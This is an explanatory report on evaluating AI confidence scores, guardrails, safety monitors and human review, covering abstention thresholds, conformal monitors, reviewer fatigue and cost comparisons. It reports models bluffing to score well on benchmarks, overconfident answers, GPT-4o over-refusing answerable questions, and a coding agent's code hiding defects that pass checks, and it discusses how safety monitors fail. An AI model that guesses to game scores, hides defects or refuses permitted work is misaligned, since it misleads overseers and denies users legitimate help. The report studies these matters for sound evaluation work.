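$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1-\frac{c_a}{c_w}.$$

A confidence score can decide whether to release an answer or send it to review if the answer is released only when the expected cost of an error is less than the cost of a review. This is usually called Chow's rule, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a wrong answer costs $10 and a review costs $1, the threshold is 90% confidence, because a 10% chance of a $10 error costs $1 on average.

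With the informative score, the operator reviews the 200 hard questions for $200 and pays $160 for the 16 errors on the easy ones, a total of $360 if reviewers catch every error they see. With the constant score, every answer is exactly at the threshold, and the total is $1,000 whether the operator reviews everything or nothing. The "too low" score also costs $1,000, because all its probabilities are below 90% and every answer goes to review. Good discrimination therefore doesn't help an operator who compares uncalibrated probabilities with a threshold based on prices. Fixing this costs little, though, because a labelled sample would show that a score of 60% really means 98%.

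An operator who has set a maximum error rate, rather than a price per error, needs only a labelled sample and the order of the scores. The operator can lower the threshold until the error rate measured on the sample reaches the maximum, whether or not the scores are accurate probabilities.

The same reasoning applies to a guardrail that can release, refuse or escalate a request. If the request has probability $q$ of being harmful, releasing it costs $q\,c_U$ on average, refusing it costs $(1-q)\,c_F$, and escalating it costs $c_h$. If an unsafe release costs $50, a false refusal $5 and a review $1, the guardrail should release requests with $q$ below 2%, refuse those with $q$ above 80% and escalate the rest. If a false refusal costs only $1, escalation is never the cheapest option, because refusing never costs more on average than a review.

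These thresholds are valid only if the probabilities are accurate on live traffic. If a developer calibrates a guardrail on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, but real traffic has one harmful request for every 100 legitimate ones, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 1%, and a score of 99% to about 50%. An operator who applied the 80% threshold without correcting for this difference would refuse many requests that should go to a reviewer. AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are.

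### Error rate against coverage

An evaluator can show how useful a confidence score is by ranking answers from the highest score to the lowest, then plotting the error rate among released answers against the share released. In the example, the error rate with the constant score is about 10% whatever share is released. With the informative score, it is 10% if the system releases everything, 6.4% if it releases 90% and 2% if it releases 80%. Under a 5% limit on errors among released answers, the system could release about 86% of its answers using the informative score, but no threshold on the constant score would meet the limit.

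The "too low" score has the same curve as the informative one because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. A more accurate model has a lower curve even if its scores are uninformative, so a low error rate at one coverage doesn't prove that the scores are good. To check the scores, readers can look at how much the error rate falls as coverage shrinks.

### Tests that reward guessing

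The quality measure counts unanswered requests as failures, which rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks have this fault and that developers who optimise for them train their models to bluff. In the paper's comparison, a model that always guesses scores higher on accuracy than an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

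Their remedy is to announce a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is then worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t,$$

which is Chow's rule with the prices rescaled. Suppose both models know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. The guesser then gets 76 right and 24 wrong.

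| Target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that admits doubt | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 70 | 73.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

At a target of 0.1, guessing still scores better than abstaining, as it should, because a 20% chance of being right is above the target. At a target of 0.9, all five invented systems score zero on legitimate requests. A refuses everything, while the other four are right on 90% of what they answer, so their penalties cancel their points. Those four could score more only by withholding the answers most likely to be wrong.

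A model won't necessarily follow a stated target. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at a target of 0.75 every version scored worse than it would have by never answering. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Abstention depended on the wording rather than the target, so a benchmark that reported only abstention rates would have made the models look cautious.

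Larger models respond more to the target. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and others in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, though all four still scored below zero on this scale at targets of 0.75 and 0.9. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question. Some models may therefore have a usable confidence score even if they apply the wrong threshold to it.

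Developers can try to train a model to apply the right confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for this, and notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. Operators can also apply the threshold to the model's score in their own software, which guarantees that a higher target never leads to more answers. This approach needs a score that is calibrated for the questions being asked. When Moon calibrated a score on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at a target of 0.75 than offering the model the option to abstain.

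### A judge that works on some documents

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that an Italian consulting firm uses to decide whether clients can release a new version of a system that answers questions from documents. A language model scores how well the documents support each answer. The tool can promote the version, send it for manual review, block it, or report that the evidence is insufficient.

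The test of the judge covered 12 public datasets, with 100 answers from each. With GPT-4o as judge, the overall AUROC was 0.78, but it ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across datasets. The test also used the Matthews correlation to measure how well the judge's pass or fail verdicts matched the reference labels at the threshold used in practice, a score of 0.8. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

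| Dataset | AUROC | Matthews correlation at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 0.620 | 0.199 |
| eManual | 0.630 | 0.040 |
| DelucionQA | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| MS MARCO | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| ExpertQA | 0.883 | 0.572 |

On eManual, the judge barely separates supported answers from unsupported ones, so the operator needs a better judge. On DelucionQA, it ranks answers well but its verdicts are poor, so a different threshold would probably be enough. An operator who saw only the verdicts would find the two cases hard to tell apart. With 100 answers per dataset, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.1, which is too little to explain the whole range of AUROCs across datasets.

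A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of only 0.60, and no threshold made its verdicts much better than chance. Reading its output would not have revealed the problem, because every reply was in the correct format and came with a plausible explanation. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require at least 100 human-labelled cases from each new domain before a judge's scores count as validated for decisions. They repeat the check whenever the judge model changes.

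The gate also has to detect when a new version is worse than the old one. In simulations where the new version was five percentage points worse, a simple comparison of pass rates promoted it 29% to 42% of the time, depending on the number of test cases. The gate's stricter setting, which estimates the probability of a meaningful decline, promoted it 22% to 35% of the time. But the stricter setting also created extra work by holding back more versions that hadn't changed, 24% against 18% for the simple comparison with 200 test cases. The simulations assume that every pass or fail verdict is correct, so a weak judge would add errors.

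### Refusing when the documents are flawed

In *RefusalBench* (not the protein-design benchmark of the same name), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise when a document can't support an answer. They started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer, then introduced flaws such as contradictions or missing facts into the question or the passage. A model should still answer if the flaw is slight and refuse if it is serious.

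GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered and missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made. For o4-mini, the figures were 17.8% and 21.5%. If answerable and unanswerable questions are equally common, GPT-4o is the better choice when a missed refusal is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false one. If nine in ten questions are answerable, the ratio rises to about 24. (The paper also reports that GPT-4o refused 88.4% of unanswerable questions, which would mean that it missed 11.6%, so its advantage may be smaller.)

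Across the models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so much of the difference between models could come from how strict they are. The models' stated confidence gives an operator little way to adjust that strictness, because they rarely expressed any doubt. Depending on the model, 73% to 99% of responses carried the highest of five confidence levels, and only 41% to 69% of those were correct. No confidence threshold can separate good responses from bad ones within that level. Part of the shortfall comes from strict grading, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason.

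The calibration error was 0.41 to 0.58 for answers and 0.23 to 0.52 for refusals, a difference that a single combined figure would have hidden. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may give more useful confidence scores, but a buyer should ask for evidence that they do.

### Thresholds with a bounded false-alarm rate

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate within a limit, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply one to a monitor that checks a model's output as it appears. The monitor, known as CRC Monitor (for conformal risk control), works in three steps:

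- A separate model, the verifier, scores the output after each step for how likely it is to be safe.
- The operator runs the verifier on $n$ outputs known to be safe and counts how many would fall below each possible threshold at some point.
- If $k$ is that number and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

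The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below the threshold. If the threshold is set using 99 safe outputs and a 5% limit on false alarms, at most four of those outputs may trigger one. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, no threshold meets the limit.

The added 1 allows for the chance that the examples were unusually easy. But the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of examples the operator might have drawn. With 99 examples, the true false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 5%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limit could allow only one false alarm among the 99 examples, and would catch less harm. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a version with this kind of stricter guarantee.

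At a given limit on false alarms, how much harm the monitor catches depends on how well the verifier distinguishes harmful outputs from safe ones. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that with a 20% limit the monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset, where the verifier had been trained for the task. On another dataset, with a general-purpose guard model as verifier, it caught 32%, compared with 54% for a more complex monitor. A 20% limit is also loose, since it would allow 2,000 interruptions among B's 10,000 legitimate requests. The operator can instead use harmful examples to limit missed harm, but then false alarms have no limit.

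The limit must also apply to the error that matters. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which a conformal guarantee held but did not indicate how often an automated decision would be wrong.

All these guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the live requests come from the same distribution. The assumption fails when users send new kinds of request, when the developer updates the model, or when attackers adapt to the monitor. Suppose a threshold causes false alarms on 2% of general questions and 30% of chemistry questions. If a tenth of the questions are about chemistry, the overall rate is 4.8%, within a 5% limit. If chemistry grows to half the traffic, the overall rate rises to 16%, although neither the monitor nor its threshold has changed. The guarantee covers only the overall rate, so chemistry questions could have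 a 30% false alarm rate even while the limit was met.

### The figures a joint report needs

A report that compares whole systems should give these figures for any score that decides what happens to a request.

| Figure | Use |
|---|---|
| Error rate and coverage at the deployed threshold | Shows what the buyer will get at the current setting |
| Error rate at several other coverages | Lets buyers with other limits choose their own threshold |
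| AUROC | Shows whether a new threshold could help or the score itself is too weak |
| Actual error rate among cases scored near the threshold | Shows whether a price-based rule will release the right cases |
| Share of cases with the highest score | Shows how many cases no threshold can separate |

ECE and the Brier score are optional because both average over the whole range of scores, while an operator's decisions depend mainly on the scores near the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, the decision on an answer scored at 99% is the same whether such answers are right 99% or 97% of the time.

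The evaluator should report correctness and harm separately, and answers separately from refusals. It should also break the figures down by subject and language, and by kind of harm where the buyer would weigh those harms differently. Suppose a system gives every answer a confidence of 90%, and is right on 95% of 800 general questions and 70% of 200 medical ones. Its overall calibration is perfect, but a clinic that relied on it for medical questions would see three times as many errors as it expected.

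The number of labelled cases limits how many groups an evaluator can check. Checking a 90% score to within five percentage points takes about 140 cases near the threshold in each group. For a guardrail that releases requests below a 2% chance of harm, telling a true rate of 2% from one of 4% takes around 500. Most evaluators can label enough cases for only a few groups, and should start with those where a wrong decision would have the worst consequences.

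## How much human review does a good score depend on?

An operator who sends doubtful cases to people can lower the rates of unsafe release and false refusal at once. System D, for example, is system C plus human reviewers, so a buyer who installs D's software without hiring reviewers will get C's results. Evaluators therefore need to report how much work the reviewers do and how well they do it.

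### Measuring the reviewers' work

| Measure | How to calculate it | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | time spent reviewing ÷ cases reviewed | 2 |
| Cases per reviewer-hour | cases finished ÷ hours the operator pays for | 30 at most |
| Share of alarms that are real | harmful cases sent to reviewers ÷ all cases sent to reviewers | at least 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Queue time | wait before a review starts | 38 minutes |
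| Reviewer miss rate | planted harmful cases that reviewers approve ÷ all planted harmful cases | unknown |

Speed alone is a poor measure of review, because a reviewer who approves everything after ten seconds finishes 360 cases an hour. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) suggests measuring catches per unit of reviewer capacity. D's reviewers stop six harmful outputs in ten hours, or 0.6 an hour.

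The last row matters because D still has two unsafe releases. If the software escalated those two, the reviewers missed two of the eight harmful cases they saw; otherwise they caught every one they saw. An operator can estimate the reviewers' miss rate by planting harmful cases among the real ones. The sample has to be fairly large, because reviewers who stop all of 30 planted cases could still have a true miss rate of about 10%.

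Planted cases can also be easier to spot than the system's real mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to check for this, intended mainly for AI models that test other models' code. The check divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. If reviewers miss 30% of the system's own errors and 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 3, so a test using only planted cases would understate their miss rate by a factor of three. Ghanem adds that people who read a model's verdict before forming their own view are no longer an independent check. Planted cases should therefore come with the same kind of confident explanation that reviewers normally see.

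### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

D's reviews take two minutes, but its users wait 40. Suppose one reviewer can finish $\mu$ cases an hour and is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

$$W=\frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}.$$

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review |
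|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 36 | 100% | rises by 12 minutes every hour |

D's wait is calculated from the formula for a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time. In the last row, six more cases arrive each hour than the reviewer can finish, so after an eight-hour day 48 cases are waiting, and the last to arrive will wait 96 minutes. An evaluator who tested the system with 24 cases an hour would have reported an eight-minute wait, but traffic has to grow by only half to reach the rate in the last row.

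Testing reviewers with planted cases can overload them. At 28.5 real cases an hour, adding one planted case for every ten real ones raises arrivals to about 31 an hour, which is more than one person can handle.

A second reviewer would cut D's average wait from 38 minutes to about 35 seconds. Each reviewer would then be busy less than half the time, so at $30 an hour a review would cost about $2.10 instead of $1.05. An operator who doesn't want to pay this can let the queue grow, press reviewers to work faster, or leave some alarms unread. Conklin and colleagues cite a vendor's survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't act on 67% of them. The problem may grow as companies deploy more agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

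### Equal accuracy, unequal review

*READY or Not* shows how much the need for human review can differ between systems that look equally good. It tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent reads a patient's record, answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and states its confidence. The operator accepts answers at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

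If the agent handles a share $c$ of cases alone and gets a share $a$ of those right, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the rest right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h.$$

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent and its reviewers qualified at a target of 76% only if the lower 95% confidence bound on their reliability was at least 76%. No clinician reviewed anything in the test. The researchers assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

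Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, a difference of one case in 375. People had to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 to qualify, but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60). The published figures imply that about 84% of the Sonnet answers accepted without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

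Both agents ended up well above the target, with estimated reliabilities of 85.6% for Sonnet and 82.8% for GPT-5.4, because the researchers had built in a margin of five percentage points and because an agent that states only a few confidence levels offers only a few thresholds. Having so few thresholds can distort comparisons at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen had the better confidence scores, but Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

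The arrangement with Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most reliable, at 90%. It needed people to review every case, so the 90% is just the assumed accuracy of the reviewers. A leaderboard that showed only the combined system's reliability would rank it first.

The assumption about reviewers also affects the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. The last column averages over 496 policies, one for each combination of the 16 agents and 31 reliability targets.

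| Assumed reviewer accuracy | GPT-5.4: cases reviewed | Sonnet 5: cases reviewed | Average over 496 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

The two agents need almost the same amount of review if reviewers are always right, but their review rates differ by 27 percentage points if reviewers are right 80% of the time. Lowering the assumed reviewer accuracy from 90% to 80% raises the average review rate by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies then send every case to a person.

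The definition of success matters too. If an audit also has to be free of serious faults in how the agent reached its answer, GPT-5.4 needs 46.9% review and Sonnet 41.6%. (The paper's text says that neither agent is then deployable, but its table shows both qualifying.)

A buyer can calculate the minimum reviewer accuracy each system needs to qualify, rather than guess how accurate the reviewers are. With the thresholds chosen for the main comparison, the minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. The buyer can then test its own reviewers against those figures. The test should use cases the agent would escalate, because these are probably harder than average.

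### A model of a tiring reviewer

*READY or Not* assumes that reviewers are equally accurate however many cases they see. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if they get tired. A guard scores each action that a coding agent proposes, such as deleting files or deploying code, and sends those above a threshold to a person. On the $n$th review, the chance that this person judges a dangerous action correctly is

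$$r(n)=\max\bigl(0.2,\; 1-0.02\,\max(0,\,n-k)\bigr),$$

where $k$ is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to that point, then loses two percentage points with each further review until accuracy reaches 20%.

Escalating more actions can let more harm through. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a shift, 20 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the guard escalates the 40 most suspicious actions, including 18 of the dangerous ones, about three dangerous actions get through. The guard doesn't escalate two, and the reviewer misses about one of the other 18. If the guard escalates all 100, the reviewer sees every dangerous action but misses about nine, because most of the reviews happen after the reviewer has started to tire.

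Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions that he had labelled himself.

| Reviewer capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the best setting sends the reviewer far more actions than the stated capacity, about 80 when the capacity is 25. The guard is too weak on these deliberately difficult actions to decide many of them alone, so the operator has to either rely on its unreliable decisions or overwork the reviewer.

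As Turan says, this is a modelling result and not a study of people. The formula assumes that accuracy falls with each extra review, which builds in a penalty for escalating too much. It also overstates the accuracy of fresh reviewers by assuming they never make a mistake, and understates that of tired ones by assuming they never recover after a break. The best share to escalate depends on these assumptions and on one small set of actions. The labels are debatable too. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

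### People checking a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

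Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Beginners fixed it in 17% of their tasks and advanced programmers in 57%. When participants missed a defect and rated their confidence in the result, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence therefore can't replace testing them on planted cases.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking catches more. But a target of ten tasks an hour would allow six minutes per task, which is about how long these participants spent when they missed defects.

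These results don't support Turan's picture of a perfect reviewer who gradually declines. Participants missed most defects from the start, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen the results of their earlier solutions. But six tasks are too few to test what happens after hundreds of reviews.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the catch rate was about 40% both before and after people had seen a visible failure. If the effect is real, telling reviewers about each planted case will probably make them unusually alert for the next one.

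Part of the difficulty may be that people can accept an agent's work without understanding it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that users of coding agents could finish tasks without understanding the code.

The 39% figure should not be applied to clinicians, but it shows how demanding an assumption of 90% reviewer accuracy can be. Suppose an agent is right on half the cases it escalates, and reviewers approve all of those but correct only 39% of the others. Reviewers would then reach the right answer on about 70% of escalated cases. That is just enough for Sonnet 5 to qualify in *READY or Not*, but not for GPT-5.4.

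### Epic's sepsis alert

Hospital staff have had to check automated alarms for years. In 2018, Epic, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An outside validation in 2021 drew attention to its weak performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several such validations.

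Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version was better at all four systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

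The review workload still differed greatly between hospitals. The published rates imply that the new version would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients at the University of Michigan, 25 of them correctly, and about 50 of every 1,000 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, 11 of them correctly. It would catch 60% of cases at both hospitals, so a buyer who compared only catch rates wouldn't know that staff in Michigan would have nearly four times as many flagged patients to check for every 1,000 patients.

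The share of alarms that are real also depends on what counts as an alarm. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alarm, and treated it as real if sepsis followed within four hours. By that count, 2% to 4% of alarms were real, and staff would have had to make 24 to 69 evaluations for each real one. At five minutes each, that is between two and nearly six hours of work. Hospitals can reduce this work by silencing repeat alerts, and the researchers simulated doing so for eight hours after each alert. Their figures don't show whether staff grew tired of the alarms or began to ignore them.

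### When the harm is severe or irreversible

Defenders of heavy review can reply that it is worth paying for if a mistake could kill someone or permanently destroy data. On price alone, they are usually right. Review costs D $50 for each unsafe release it prevents. If the reviewers caught only half as many, the figure would be $100, which is still far less than the cost of a $10,000 harm.

But weighting harm heavily can't justify extra reviews that let more harm through. Turan treats allowing one of the most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty if reviewers never tire. In his model of a reviewer who does tire, that policy lets through more dangerous actions than a more selective one.

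When the potential harm is severe, it is better to hire more reviewers than to give each one more cases. In the invented shift, four reviewers with 25 cases each would catch all 20 dangerous actions. Having two people check the same case can also help, but less than it might seem, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In the coding study, participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% of the time in the hardest. If cases were split evenly between those two levels of difficulty, one reviewer would catch about 42% of errors, and two working separately would catch 55%. A calculation that treated all cases as equally difficult would predict 66% for two reviewers.

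Operators can also save reviewers' attention for the actions that need it most. Ghanem would decide how much autonomy to allow partly by how serious and reversible the consequences are. A reviewer should approve the deletion of a customer database before it happens. If an agent edits a draft and the operator keeps the old version, the reviewer can check a sample of such edits afterwards, so users don't have to wait.

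Ghanem's other criteria include how urgent the decision is, since waiting for a reviewer can also do irreversible harm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality associated with each hour's delay in treating sepsis. A hospital that held every alert in a 40-minute queue to filter out false alarms would add most of an hour to that delay.

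## When are cost and latency figures comparable?

D's users wait 40 minutes partly because of how the operator staffs its review team. The cost and speed of software also depend on how an operator runs it. Qwen3Guard 8B is the leading guardrail for plain harmful requests in BELLS-O. Waibl and colleagues put its cost at $0.129 per 1,000 prompts when it handles them one at a time, and at $0.004, about a thirtieth as much, when it handles the same prompts in batches of 512.

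### One guardrail, two prices

An operator that runs its own model pays for chip time. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt on an H100 chip that rents for $2.39 an hour, so an hour's rent covers about 18,500 prompts. A chip can also process many prompts at once, and in the batched run an older A100 chip at $1.50 an hour processed about 350,000 prompts an hour. The cost per prompt was about thirty times lower in the batched run, but the A100 is also cheaper to rent and slower, so that difference doesn't measure the effect of batching alone.

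The choice between these figures decides whether Qwen3Guard looks expensive.

| System | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, one prompt at a time | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b, through an API | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B, through an API | $0.029 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, in batches | $0.004 |

API prices already reflect batching, because the provider combines requests from many customers, so the figure in the first row is too high to compare with them. The last row is a fair comparison only for an operator with enough traffic to fill the batches, since the A100 costs $1.50 an hour even when idle. At 1,000 prompts an hour, Qwen3Guard would cost $1.50 per 1,000 prompts. It becomes cheaper than gpt-oss-120b only above about 23,000 prompts an hour.

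Batching also makes each user wait longer. The A100's average of 10 milliseconds per prompt is the total time divided by the number of prompts. If all 512 prompts in a batch finish together, each takes about five seconds. The $0.004 cost and the 0.19-second wait therefore come from two different ways of running the guardrail, so a chart that combined them would show a system nobody has tested.

Even without batching, an operator can lower costs by keeping the chip busier, but requests then wait longer. This table applies the reviewer queueing formula to Qwen3Guard on the H100.

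| Share of time the chip is busy | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Average time per prompt, including the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.26 | 0.4 s |
| 80% | $0.16 | 1.0 s |
| 95% | $0.14 | 3.8 s |

### Networks, prompts and prices

Waibl and colleagues timed every API call from one server in the United States. They ran some guardrails themselves, and those times include no network delay, which makes these guardrails look faster than the API services. On content moderation, specialised guardrails were about five times as fast as general-purpose models among all systems, but about three times as fast among API services alone.

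Latency also depends on the length of the test prompts. PIGuard and Lakera Guard both averaged 0.21 seconds on the jailbreak and injection tests. But PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds on five of the six datasets and 1.1 seconds on the other, which contains long prompts. An operator with short prompts could expect PIGuard to be about seven times as fast as its average.

Caching can change the cost of an API by a similar amount. Suppose every request includes the same 900-token instruction and 100 tokens of new text, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse stored text. Input costs then fall by 81%. If the provider charges a quarter more than normal to store the text, a customer who sends only one request pays about 22% more for input than without caching. Waibl and colleagues left explicit caching off so that providers without it wouldn't be at a disadvantage, but an operator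 that sends the same instruction thousands of times an hour would probably pay less than the benchmark's figures.

Prices can also change after a test. Waibl and colleagues used Lakera Guard's free tier, so its cost appears as zero, which no other system can beat. A company that outgrew the free tier would presumably have to pay. Evaluators should report the date of their prices and the number of tokens each system used, so that readers can recalculate the cost later. Token counts alone can't replace cost figures, because providers divide text into tokens differently.

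### From accuracy alone to accuracy and cost

Researchers who test AI agents faced this problem before most guardrail evaluators did. An agent can call a model repeatedly, so a developer can often raise accuracy slightly by making many more calls. Suppose one agent solves 90 of 100 problems at a total cost of $10, and another solves 91 at a total cost of $100. The second would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard, but its one extra correct answer costs $90.

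*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations should control for cost. It ran each coding agent five times on the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark and plotted average accuracy against total API cost. It also plotted accuracy against running time.

The paper notes that an operator can combine two agents by sending each request to one of them at random. If one agent is right 70% of the time for $1 and another 90% of the time for $5, sending half the requests to each gives 80% for an average of $3. A third agent that scored 76% for $3 would be on the frontier of single agents, but the mixture would be more accurate at the same average cost. Waiting times at a high percentile don't average out this way, because if the $5 agent is slow, half the users still wait for it.

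The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), or HAL, applies the same approach to many benchmarks. According to *ParEvalLayer* (2026), HAL standardises how evaluators run different models and scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). For each combination of model and scaffold, HAL lists the accuracy and cost of the best run and whether the combination is on the frontier. It also charts the tokens each agent used.

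Comparing agents by their best run favours those with erratic results or more attempts. If an agent's accuracy has a standard deviation of three percentage points between runs, the best of five runs will average about 3.5 points above its true accuracy. HAL's charts show the lowest and highest results, so readers can see how much the runs varied. But a buyer should expect the average, which *AI Agents That Matter* reported.

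### Eleven systems as customers receive them

Most benchmarks name only the model, but a customer also depends on the company that hosts it. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested eleven hosted systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, but they tested none of its products. They wrote the tasks themselves and keep them private, so outsiders can't check them.

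Qwen3.6-27B scored differently on each of three hosts in runs done before the main results. It scored 26.1 out of 100 on the first, which accepted only four images per request, although some tasks need 13. It scored 62.3 on the second, which cut answers off at 32,768 tokens despite advertising a limit eight times as high. On the third, it scored 68.3. Each host had only one run, so chance may explain some of the gap between the last two. A buyer who combined the best score with the price of the lowest-scoring host could still be badly misled.

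Stenstrom and colleagues now check whether a host can handle the tasks before scoring it. If it can't, they withhold the result instead of recording a zero. Failures after that point count toward the score. Leaving out failed responses would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna from 78.7 to 90.1 and moved it from fifth place to first.

### Cost per call and cost per completed task

The figures in this table are calculated from the costs, token counts and efficiency scores that Stenstrom and colleagues published. A partly correct task counts as a fraction of a completed one.

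| System | Cost per task attempted | Share completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1.9¢ | 77% | 2.5¢ |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.5¢ | 56% | 8.0¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.6¢ | 82% | 8.0¢ |
| GLM-5.2 with GLM-5V-Turbo | 12.0¢ | 43% | 27.6¢ |
| Kimi K3 | 20.5¢ | 75% | 27.2¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9¢ | 90% | 32.1¢ |

Qwen3.5 costs about a third less than Luna per attempted task, but the two cost the same per completed task. GLM is also cheaper than Kimi K3 per attempted task, but not per completed task. Cost per attempted task is misleading here because cheap failures lower a system's average cost without completing any tasks.

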